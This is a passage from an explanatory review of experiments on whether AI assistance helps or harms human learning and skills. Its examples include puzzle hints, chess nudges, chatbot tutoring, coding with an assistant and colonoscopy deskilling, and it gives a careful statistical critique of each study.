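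Transparent models helped people learn from AI, meaning that they later made better predictions on their own, especially when the rule used only a few factors. A rule such as "start from a base price, then add a fixed amount per square metre and per bathroom" is short enough to remember and apply to the next house. Black boxes and more complex transparent models instead helped people learn about the AI, and they became less likely to give its advice too little weight. Perhaps a simple rule makes it easy to find something to disagree with, such as leaving out the garden.

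Both kinds of learning affect how accurate people are with the AI. Suppose someone's final estimate is a weighted average of the AI's estimate and their own, with weight *w* on the AI's. If the AI's typical error is *a*, the person's is *h* and the errors are unrelated, the typical error of the final estimate is

√(w²a² + (1 − w)²h²)

Learning from AI reduces *h*, and learning about AI moves *w* closer to its best value. The figures below are invented to match the pattern Jiang and colleagues found. Errors are in thousands of dollars, and the AI's typical error is always 20.

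| Person and model | Own error (*h*) | Weight on the AI (*w*) | Error with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able, simple transparent model | 40 | 0.50 | 22.4 |
| Less able, moderately complex transparent model | 45 | 0.70 | 19.4 |
| Less able, black box | 60 | 0.75 | 21.2 |
| More able, simple transparent model | 28 | 0.30 | 20.5 |
| More able, moderately complex transparent model | 29 | 0.45 | 18.3 |
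| More able, black box | 30 | 0.60 | 17.0 |

In the experiment, people who were poor at the task did best with a moderately complex transparent model, which gave them some of both kinds of learning. People who were already good at it did best with a black box. They had less to learn about house prices and were more inclined to ignore good advice, a tendency the black box reduced.

These rankings are for performance with the AI. In the invented figures, the less able person makes smaller errors with the black box than with the simple model, but would make much larger errors if the AI became unavailable (60 after using the black box, compared with 40 after using the simple model). A company that chose a model by its employees' assisted performance could therefore choose one that trains them poorly. People can also give the AI more weight on average without knowing when it is wrong. Someone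 who has learned to trust a black box may trust it just as much on an unusual house that it prices badly.

### Hints that reveal more or less

If ready answers reduce learning, a small hint might do less harm than a large one. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, tested this in May 2026 with the same kind of six-object logic puzzle and three phases as the August study described earlier.

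In the middle phase, two groups could ask a simulated AI for help once per puzzle. If they asked and went on to solve the puzzle, they lost 0.2 points. In one group the help revealed the position of one random object, and in the other it revealed three. Six objects can be in 720 orders. Knowing one position reduces this to 120, and knowing three reduces it to 6. The AI was always right and gave no reasons. Of 160 recruits, Wu and colleagues analysed 132, with 42 in the group without AI, 47 in the one-object group and 43 in the three-object group.

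On the final test, people who had been able to get one-object hints placed fewer objects correctly per minute than people who had never had AI. The paper calls this difference significant, but its p-value is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. People who had been able to get three-object hints didn't differ significantly from the group without AI on the test, and did somewhat better than that group during practice (p < 0.10).

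Wu and colleagues suggest that one-object hints interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Some hints repeated a position that the clues had already given. The researchers' evidence is that people in this group placed fewer objects correctly on puzzles where they asked for help than on those where they didn't. But people probably ask for help with the puzzles they find hardest, so they might have done even worse on them without help.

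The hints also differed from explanations, which can teach people facts they can use again, such as that avocados are fatty. A revealed position mainly helped with the puzzle at hand. It could also help with later puzzles, because some objects had marks that made certain positions more likely, but everyone could learn this pattern from the full solutions. Neither hint explained how to reason from the clues, so people had to learn that from their own attempts and the solutions.

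#### Stronger and weaker solvers

Wu and colleagues also report that three-object hints widened the gap between strong and weak solvers, whom they divided by speed on the pre-test. On the final test, the stronger solvers in the three-object group placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute and the weaker ones placed 2.63. Without AI, the stronger solvers placed 4.82 and the weaker ones 3.36. The gap was significant in the three-object group (p < 0.01) and just short of significant without AI (p = 0.06).

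The difference between the two gaps, 2.56 and 1.46, could easily be due to chance. A p-value of 0.06 implies that the gap without AI, 1.46, has a standard error of about 0.75. Even if we knew the other gap exactly, the difference of 1.10 would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

In the paper, the 24 people who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles did worse on the final test than people with similar pre-test results who had never asked for help. They took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.15 objects correctly, compared with 78 seconds and 4.99 objects for their matches. The 36 people who asked less often did about as well as their own matches, or slightly better.

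As in other comparisons of heavy and light users, matching on the pre-test can't remove differences in interest or effort. Of the 90 people who could ask for help, 30 never did, and some of them were probably matched with heavy users. The randomised groups provide better evidence on the hints, but it is weak.

### Naming the move or flagging the moment

Chess gives researchers a clear way to separate giving an answer from prompting someone to think. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues) describes an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the AI named the best move at critical moments. In others, it only indicated at those moments that a strong move existed and left the player to find it, and in the rest it gave no help.

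Named moves and flags both helped players make better moves at critical moments, and named moves helped more. But after following a named move, players made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves, while after a flag they went on to play better. Strong players got over 70% of the benefit of a named move from a flag alone, and weaker players got less.

Poulidis and colleagues measured later moves in the same game, when the player was in a position reached through somebody else's idea, so their result doesn't show that named moves reduce what players know. A strong move often begins a plan, and a player who doesn't understand the plan will struggle to continue it. The same player might do just as well as before in a new game. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) describes a better design for measuring learning, in which people played three games without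 instruction, three with it and three more without it on each of three consecutive days.

The 12-week chess programme described earlier gives better evidence. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, an overview of its software, the software flagged critical moments for all students. After they moved, it told them whether they had played the best move and, if they hadn't, showed it to them with an explanation. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move in advance. These students improved by only 30%, compared with 64% for the rest.

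Both groups could therefore see answers, but the students without the button saw them only after trying to find the move, much like the people who learned nutrition facts from feedback with explanations. This is good evidence, collected over months instead of minutes, that answers are more useful for learning when they come after an attempt.

Students with the button improved less partly because they practised less. INSEAD Knowledge reports that they played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using the button made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%, which would account for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The rest would have to come from learning less in each game.

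The students who asked for help with positions that were difficult but within their reach lost the most. Asking about very easy or very hard positions made little difference. Students chose when to ask, so this pattern is less reliable than the comparison between the groups, but it is what we'd expect if the harm comes from skipping useful work. An AI tutor might therefore do little harm by revealing moves that a student has no realistic chance of finding.

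Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, adds that both groups improved more than students without access to the platform. Those students hadn't taken part in the study, so they may have been less keen to begin with. The platform also offered games, quizzes and bonuses of up to $150, any of which could have helped. Still, the button seems to have reduced students' learning without preventing it. When asked what they wanted in future training, 40% of the students who had the button chose no tips at all, the most common choice.

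### Right answers with wrong reasons

An AI can give the right answer but the wrong reason for it. This is more likely with language models because their explanation of an answer may not reflect how they produced it. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) studied what people learn from such explanations by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian.

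Participants first read a description of each style. They then classified six images alone, twelve with or without AI, and six more alone. GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the researchers made sure it was always right. The wrong explanations mentioned features that were visible in the image but described the building in terms of another style. Each group had 40 people.

| | Practice | Post-test | Change from pre-test, in points | Score for describing the styles |
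|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues predicted that wrong explanations would make people worse at classifying buildings on their own. The post-test didn't confirm this. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 9 points lower than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.085, 95% interval from about −1 to 20 points). The two groups also improved by nearly the same amount from the pre-test, which implies that the group with correct explanations started about 7 points ahead.

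The paper nevertheless concludes that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task. It bases this partly on how far scores fell when the AI was no longer available, which was 23 points in the group with wrong explanations and 20 points in the group with correct ones. But these falls mainly reflect the loss of a tool that was always right, since scores also fell by 23 points in the group that received advice without explanations.

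There is somewhat better evidence that wrong explanations confused people about the reasons. At the end, people described each style in their own words, and a language model marked the answers. People who had seen wrong explanations scored lower than people who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046 after correction), but not significantly lower than people who had seen correct explanations or had no AI. The wrong explanations may have interfered with people's memory of the descriptions at the start.

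People given wrong explanations also had more to read than the advice-only group, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of wrong information with the effect of extra reading. Researchers could separate these effects by giving another group explanations that sound like reasons but contain no useful information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) included such "placebic" explanations in an experiment that used chess puzzles to teach two attacking tactics, forks and pins.

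#### What people learn from answers alone

The people who got only the AI's answers improved by 13.8 points, as much as those who also got correct explanations. This seems to contradict the nutrition experiments, in which people learned little when the AI gave them the answer.

The results may differ because some answers help more with the next case than others. In the architecture study, people saw four correctly labelled buildings in each style, and someone can learn to recognise a style from labelled examples without being able to describe it. In the nutrition experiments, people had one practice question per fact, and learning that the meal on the left has more fat doesn't tell them which ingredient was responsible. The labels also have to be reliable. In the bird-identification study, where half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, people who saw only the suggestions showed no average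 gain.

Whether answers alone can teach depends on the task. Answers may be enough when people can pick up a visual pattern from many correct examples. When people need a fact or a method that the answers don't reveal, they have to get it from an explanation or work it out themselves.

### Learning an AI's mistakes

People can pick up a wrong pattern in the same way. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 86 medical students. The students classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, as in the experiment on warnings in the first section. They had learned and practised this rule before the AI appeared.

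Half of the students then classified 60 samples with AI advice, and the other half classified them alone. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on all 10 that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. Neither group learned the right answers. Afterwards, everyone classified 25 new samples alone. Five had the 40/60 mix, and five had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer.

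| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 40/60 samples, during AI use | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on 40/60 samples, afterwards | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on other samples with a right answer, afterwards | 0% | 2% |
| Evenly split samples classified as the AI had classified the 40/60 samples | 76% | 39% |

Without the AI, the students still made about three-quarters as many errors on the 40/60 samples as they had made with it. Vicente and colleagues analysed the answers as if each were independent, although each student gave several. This makes the p-values too small, but the main result is large enough to remain statistically significant. Even if all the later errors came from 11 of the 43 students in the AI group and one student in the control group, each of whom got every 40/60 sample wrong, comparing those numbers of students would give a p-value of about 0.003. The AI group's advantage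 on the other samples is much less certain, because a few careless students in the control group could have produced it.

Vicente and colleagues interpret the results for evenly split samples as a sign that the error spread to new cases. A simpler explanation is that the students learned the AI's rule. Suppose dark cells indicate disease. The AI called samples with 30% dark cells healthy and samples with 40% or more diseased, as it would if its cut-off were around 35% instead of 50%. Anyone who adopted that cut-off would also call an evenly split sample diseased. The students never saw any explanation, but they could have learned the cut-off from the AI's answers.

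Some students may also have followed the AI deliberately. They knew the disease only from a short description, and the instructions presented the AI as a system developed to help doctors detect it early. A student who saw the AI repeatedly label samples with 40% dark cells as diseased might reasonably have concluded that the real cut-off was lower than the one in the instructions. Students who made more of these errors also rated the AI as more accurate and more helpful. Researchers could ask students afterwards what rule they used and why, to find out whether they had mislearned the rule or were deferring to the AI.

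As with the scarred scans, an overall score would have hidden most of the problem. On the 20 final samples that had a right answer, the AI group was correct about 93% of the time and the control group about 98%.

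## Experiments on chatbots that can do the work

A general-purpose chatbot can solve a whole equation or write a whole program, so people who use one can finish a practice task without doing any of the thinking the task was meant to prompt. If AI advice often takes the place of learning, experiments with these chatbots should show it most clearly. Some do, but in others people learned more with the chatbot than without it.

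### Solving problems and writing code

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high school students mathematics problems to practise and later tested them without AI. Some students practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a GPT-4 tutor instructed to protect their learning, and some without AI. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the experiment took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, with about 50 classes and four 90-minute sessions.

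| Compared with students who had no AI | Grades during practice | Grades afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

These percentages are relative, which makes the changes look large. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a 127% rise is possible only if the students without AI averaged 44% or less during practice. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the exam loss at 0.19 standard deviations, which is fairly small. If 17% of the average grade equals 0.19 standard deviations, the standard deviation is about 90% of the average. Grades can vary this much when an exam is so hard that many students score near zero.

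The experiment's main strength is that it compared two tools that use the same model, so the comparison doesn't depend on how students chose to use them. But unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor withheld solutions and gave hints that teachers had designed, and either change could have protected the students. Students in the same class also share a teacher, so 50 classes provide less information than 1,000 unrelated students would, and the tutor could have caused a small loss that the exam didn't detect.

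The tutor more than doubled practice grades but had no detectable benefit on the exam. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. Liu and colleagues later found a similar loss in an experiment with fractions and a GPT-5 assistant.

Shen and Tamkin also report a 17% loss, but theirs is in percentage points. Their 52 developers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several processes at once. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code. All the developers then took a 14-question quiz alone. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, so one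 of the figures is slightly off. Either way, the effect is 0.74 standard deviations, about four times as large as the loss in the Turkish school.

#### What 52 people can show

The developers probably learned less with the assistant (p = 0.01), but with 26 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so the loss could have been very small or large. If the true effect were 0.4 standard deviations, statistically significant results from studies of this size would average about 0.73, almost exactly what Shen and Tamkin found.

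A pilot with 20 people produced an effect of 1.7. Shen and Tamkin assumed that this was inflated and planned the main study for half that, 0.85, but the effect it found was smaller still. After the pilot, they also added hints about Python syntax, because people without AI were struggling with things unrelated to Trio.

The researchers did not give a pre-test on Trio. They recruited only people who said they had never used it, most of whom would probably have scored close to the guessing level. Participants could still have relevant knowledge from other libraries, so the researchers asked them five questions on asynchronous programming, the general technique that Trio is for. Six people in the control group got all five right, compared with three in the AI group. This imbalance is too small to explain the result. Even if people with perfect scores did 25 points better on the final quiz, having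 three more of them in a group of 26 would raise the group's average by only about 3 points.

Shen and Tamkin adjusted for how long people took on a warm-up task, but this hardly changed the estimate. The warm-up involved no asynchronous programming, so it measured general speed in Python. Adjusting for the five questions as well would have been more useful.

A bigger limitation is that the developers had little reason to learn. They earned a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could. They knew a quiz would follow, but under those conditions many people would still let the assistant write the code, as they might in a job with tight deadlines. Someone who expected to use Trio for the next year might behave differently. The experiment also had no delayed test.

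Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group, which worked without AI, learned by getting things wrong. The typical person in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Errors specific to Trio, which force people to work out how the library behaves, were also much more common without AI. This fits the quiz results, where the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it by varying only the number of errors people met.

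### Studying a topic and attempting unfamiliar work

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, which could easily have written the essay. The other group could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone took a five-question pre-test, a five-question post-test and, about a week later, a ten-question delayed test, all without AI.

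| | Score without AI access | Extra score with AI access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 56.3% | 6.7 points | 0.5 to 12.9 |
| A week later | 49.5% | 5.1 points | 0.6 to 9.6 |

(The intervals follow from the published p-values.)

The students kept about three-quarters of the gain when it is measured in percentage points. Measured in standard deviations, they kept all of it (0.27 both times), because scores vary less by chance on a ten-question test than on a five-question test. The gain is still only about half a question out of ten, and its interval almost reaches zero.

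About two-thirds of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Dividing the first gain by that share gives an effect of about 10 points for students who used AI only because they were allowed to.

Students with AI access were also 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test. Students who broke the rules scored 17.4 points higher, so Contractor and Reyes estimate that the extra rule-breaking added at most about 2.2 points (0.126 × 17.4), or a third of the gain on that test. The delayed test is better evidence of learning because looking up an answer on the first test would have helped little with new questions a week later.

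A week later the students also wrote a second essay on the same topic, with a new prompt and no AI. Graders who didn't know which group each student had been in gave the AI group higher marks for style and relevance to the prompt. The AI group also scored higher on accuracy, use of evidence and organisation, but those differences were not statistically significant.

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, and tested everyone's writing a day later. People who had practised with AI improved more, by 0.41 standard deviations according to Contractor and Reyes. Members of the public had predicted the opposite. Lira and colleagues suggest that the tool taught people by giving them good examples tailored to what they were writing.

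Consultants at Boston Consulting Group got much better results with AI but showed no sign of having learned more. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had them attempt data science tasks that the firm would normally give to specialists. One group had GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group had as much training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each person did two 90-minute tasks.

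In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, consultants using GPT-4 scored 49 points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, on a scale that compared them with data scientists. When the consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that they did better than the control group. The researchers compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

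The comparison with the control group can't show whether the consultants who used GPT-4 learned anything. The control group also spent three hours on data science, with resources that could teach them, so both groups may have learned a similar amount. Only 487 of the 986 consultants in the experiment submitted work, and those who persisted with GPT-4 may have differed from those who persisted without it.

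The consultants who had used ChatGPT became more overconfident about what it could do, and they were worse than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve. GPT-4 couldn't complete these tasks without human help, so an accurate sense of its limits would have been useful.

### What could explain the different results

| | What people did with the AI | Test without AI | Difference from people without AI |
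|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Solved mathematics problems | Mathematics exam | −0.19 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote code with a new library | Quiz on the library, minutes later | −0.74 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Read about a topic and wrote an essay | Questions on the topic, a week later | +0.27 SD |
| Lira and colleagues | Wrote cover letters | Writing test, a day later | +0.41 SD |
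| Wiles and colleagues | Attempted data science tasks | Technical questions after the tasks | No detectable gain |

The most convincing explanation is that people learn less when the AI does the part of the work that the test later requires. A student who gets a solution from a chatbot misses practice at solving problems, which is what the exam tests. The Middlebury students could have the AI draft an essay, but most of their test was about facts and mechanisms. They spent about 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching, which is probably a better way to prepare for factual questions.

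The cover letters fit this explanation less well, because the AI could do exactly what people later had to do alone. But a finished letter shows a reader what a good letter looks like, while the answer to an equation may reveal little about how to solve the next one. People also learned from Spitzer and colleagues' correctly labelled buildings without any explanation. A worked solution to an equation could also teach someone who studied it, so what people learn depends partly on how they use the AI's output.

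Incentives may also matter. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and encouraged them to work quickly. At Middlebury, each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes, and the researchers told students at the start that they would have to show what they had learned. A longer delay before the test seems less likely to explain the students' gains. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

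The tool's design clearly matters in at least one setting, since Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned it. Fan also describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people. The AI gave feedback on people's own attempts at empathic communication, and their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations. But restrictions on the tool can't be the whole explanation, because an unrestricted chatbot helped the Middlebury students and harmed the Turkish ones.

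All of these explanations, apart from the design of the tool, come from comparing different experiments. The five studies differ in people, tasks, payment and tests, so it's easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. Contractor and Reyes combined their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. They note that the losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice, and the gains from settings where it acted as a coach. This supports the substitution claim, although the tasks were not randomly assigned across experiments.

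#### Explanations based on how people chose to use the AI

Researchers often explain these results by saying that AI helps people who use it to understand and harms people who use it to avoid work. This may well be true, but the direct evidence is weak. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their AI group and sorted 24 participants by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
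|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find errors or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

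The differences are large, but each group contains only two to seven people, who chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The people who relied on it to fix errors had the lowest scores and took the longest. They probably found the tasks difficult, and might have scored badly without an assistant too. The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the control group, so even this apparently good way of using AI showed no advantage over working without it. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the analysis doesn't show that these habits caused the scores.

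Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort students' conversations into "augmentation", where the AI worked with the student, and "automation", where it did the work. They describe the two groups' results as sharply different. That is fair for the first essays, where only the automation users got much better marks, because the AI had written more of their text. The difference in learning is much less clear. On the delayed test, augmentation users scored 0.29 standard deviations above the control group and automation users 0.19. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.15 and 0.2, so a gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

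Automation users also scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group on the first test. They may have learned facts by reading the essays that ChatGPT wrote for them. If so, students can have AI write an essay and still learn its content. However, these students chose how to use the AI, so the higher scores may reflect differences between the students themselves.

### When people spend less time studying

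The Middlebury students spent about 33 minutes on the task whether or not they had AI, because they had little else to do during the session. Outside a laboratory, many people use a chatbot so that they can finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

In their data, the control group's scores rose by 25.7 points between the pre-test and the first post-test, and AI access added 6.7 points, for a total of 32.4. If learning were proportional to study time, students with AI would lose their whole advantage by studying 21% less (25.7 / 32.4 = 0.79). The real loss would probably be smaller, because the last few minutes of studying usually teach less than the first few.

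Students on ALEKS, the mathematics platform mentioned earlier, seem to have cut their time by more than that. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on the platform from 2015 to 2025. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to read and manipulate a graph on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college courses, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. There was no detectable change in the fifth grade, where children have less freedom to use chatbots.

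The researchers then looked at a related placement test that colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student should take. About one in 30 of its questions checks a randomly chosen topic. When students answered these questions under supervision, their odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same 11 quarters. If students would otherwise have got 60% right, a 25% fall in the odds would reduce that only to 53%, and the published interval corresponds to a range of 46% to just under 60%.

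Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't observe who used AI, so they looked for patterns that only AI use should produce. When nobody supervised the placement test, students answered word problems faster than before and their odds of getting them right rose by 85%. Under supervision, their speed didn't change. The researchers argue that changes in the students, the platform or the curriculum couldn't explain results that go in opposite directions.

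But the two results could have different causes. The rise in unsupervised scores is strong evidence that students used AI during the test, though it doesn't show why supervised scores fell. If students' reading had got worse over these years, for example, they would have done worse on word problems than on graphs when supervised, and using a chatbot would have hidden this when they weren't. The supervised analysis also uses only 6,698 answers from a data set of 3.2 million interactions, so the evidence is much less decisive than the size of the data set suggests. AI use during study is still the most likely single explanation, because students spent less time studying the same kind of problem.

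*The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a June 2026 working paper by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, found larger changes in Chinese secondary schools. The study followed 26,811 pupils for 30 months, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, reports that homework scores had risen by 18% six months after pupils first used AI, while the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Their scores on closed-book monthly exams fell by 20%. Losses on entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size of 18% to 24%.

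The pupils chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves. The analysis assumes that, without AI, their scores would have followed the same path as those of pupils who hadn't started. But a pupil who was losing interest in school might both turn to a chatbot and do worse in exams, and AI would then appear to have caused the lower scores. Contractor and Reyes add that the losses were concentrated among pupils who finished homework unusually fast and got high marks for it. Substitution would produce this pattern, but this again compares pupils who chose different ways of working.

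### Skills that people already use at work

None of these experiments tested for deskilling. To detect it, researchers need to test people who were already good at a task before they had AI and see how well they later do that task without AI.

#### Customer support during outages

Technical failures sometimes provide that opportunity. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that suggested replies to customers. Agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour after they got it. Contractor and Reyes cite the study as evidence that AI can help workers learn.

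During occasional outages of the assistant, agents who had used it still handled conversations faster than before they had it, and the improvement was greater among those who had used it longer. If the assistant had only been doing the work for them, their speed should have fallen back to its old level. The assistant was trained on conversations of the company's best agents, so its suggestions regularly gave everyone else good examples, much as the AI's cover letters did.

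An outage is a better test than a comparison of heavy and light users, because agents can't choose when the software will fail. But outages are rare and may come at unusual times. They also mostly show how quickly agents worked, and an agent can become faster by remembering a few useful phrases without understanding customers' problems any better. Agents who had followed the suggestions more closely did better during outages, but they may already have been keener to learn.

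#### Colonoscopy without the AI

The main evidence on the other side is the fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4% described in the first section. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

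The patients' ages and sexes don't explain the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for both left the estimated effect almost unchanged (an odds ratio of 0.69 instead of 0.70). Differences that the records don't show are a greater worry. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also suggests seasonal variation and gradual trends as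 possible explanations.

The results on days with AI also suggest that something else had changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. The difference could be chance, but if the AI helps at all, detection should have gone up. Either the doctors' skill had fallen so far that even the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients and working conditions had become less favourable on all days.

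The size of the fall varied greatly between centres.

| | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

(The figures in the last column follow from the published counts.)

Detection rates fell further at centres where they started higher, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean. That could explain why the rate fell more at Centre 3 than at Centre 2, but it less easily explains why rates fell at all four, because the researchers didn't choose the centres for their high detection rates. The overall result depends heavily on Centre 3. Without it, the fall is 4.5 points and the interval runs from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.6. Detection also fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors but by only 2.9 points among the 14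 men, with an interval that includes zero. Because so much of the result comes from a few doctors, events in one clinic could have produced it.

Some doctors accept the fall but question whether it means lost skill. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who have AI may put less effort into spotting growths and more into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure stayed at about 0.06, which is compatible with this idea, but the confidence interval is also compatible with a change of nearly half in either direction. Patients are worse off if their doctors miss adenomas when working without AI, whatever the reason. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

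Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) later looked for the same effect in a prospective study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, and did not find it. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

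| | Before | With AI | After removal | Adjusted odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment there was no sign that they had gained or lost skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, so the study can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study also had no control group, and by the last phase the less experienced doctors had been in it for about two years on average. Gains from ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

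The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. In that case, the Polish doctors would have become less attentive on AI-free days without losing the ability to find adenomas. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which doctors are most likely to overlook.

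Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI and found that the doctors' detection without it didn't decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.
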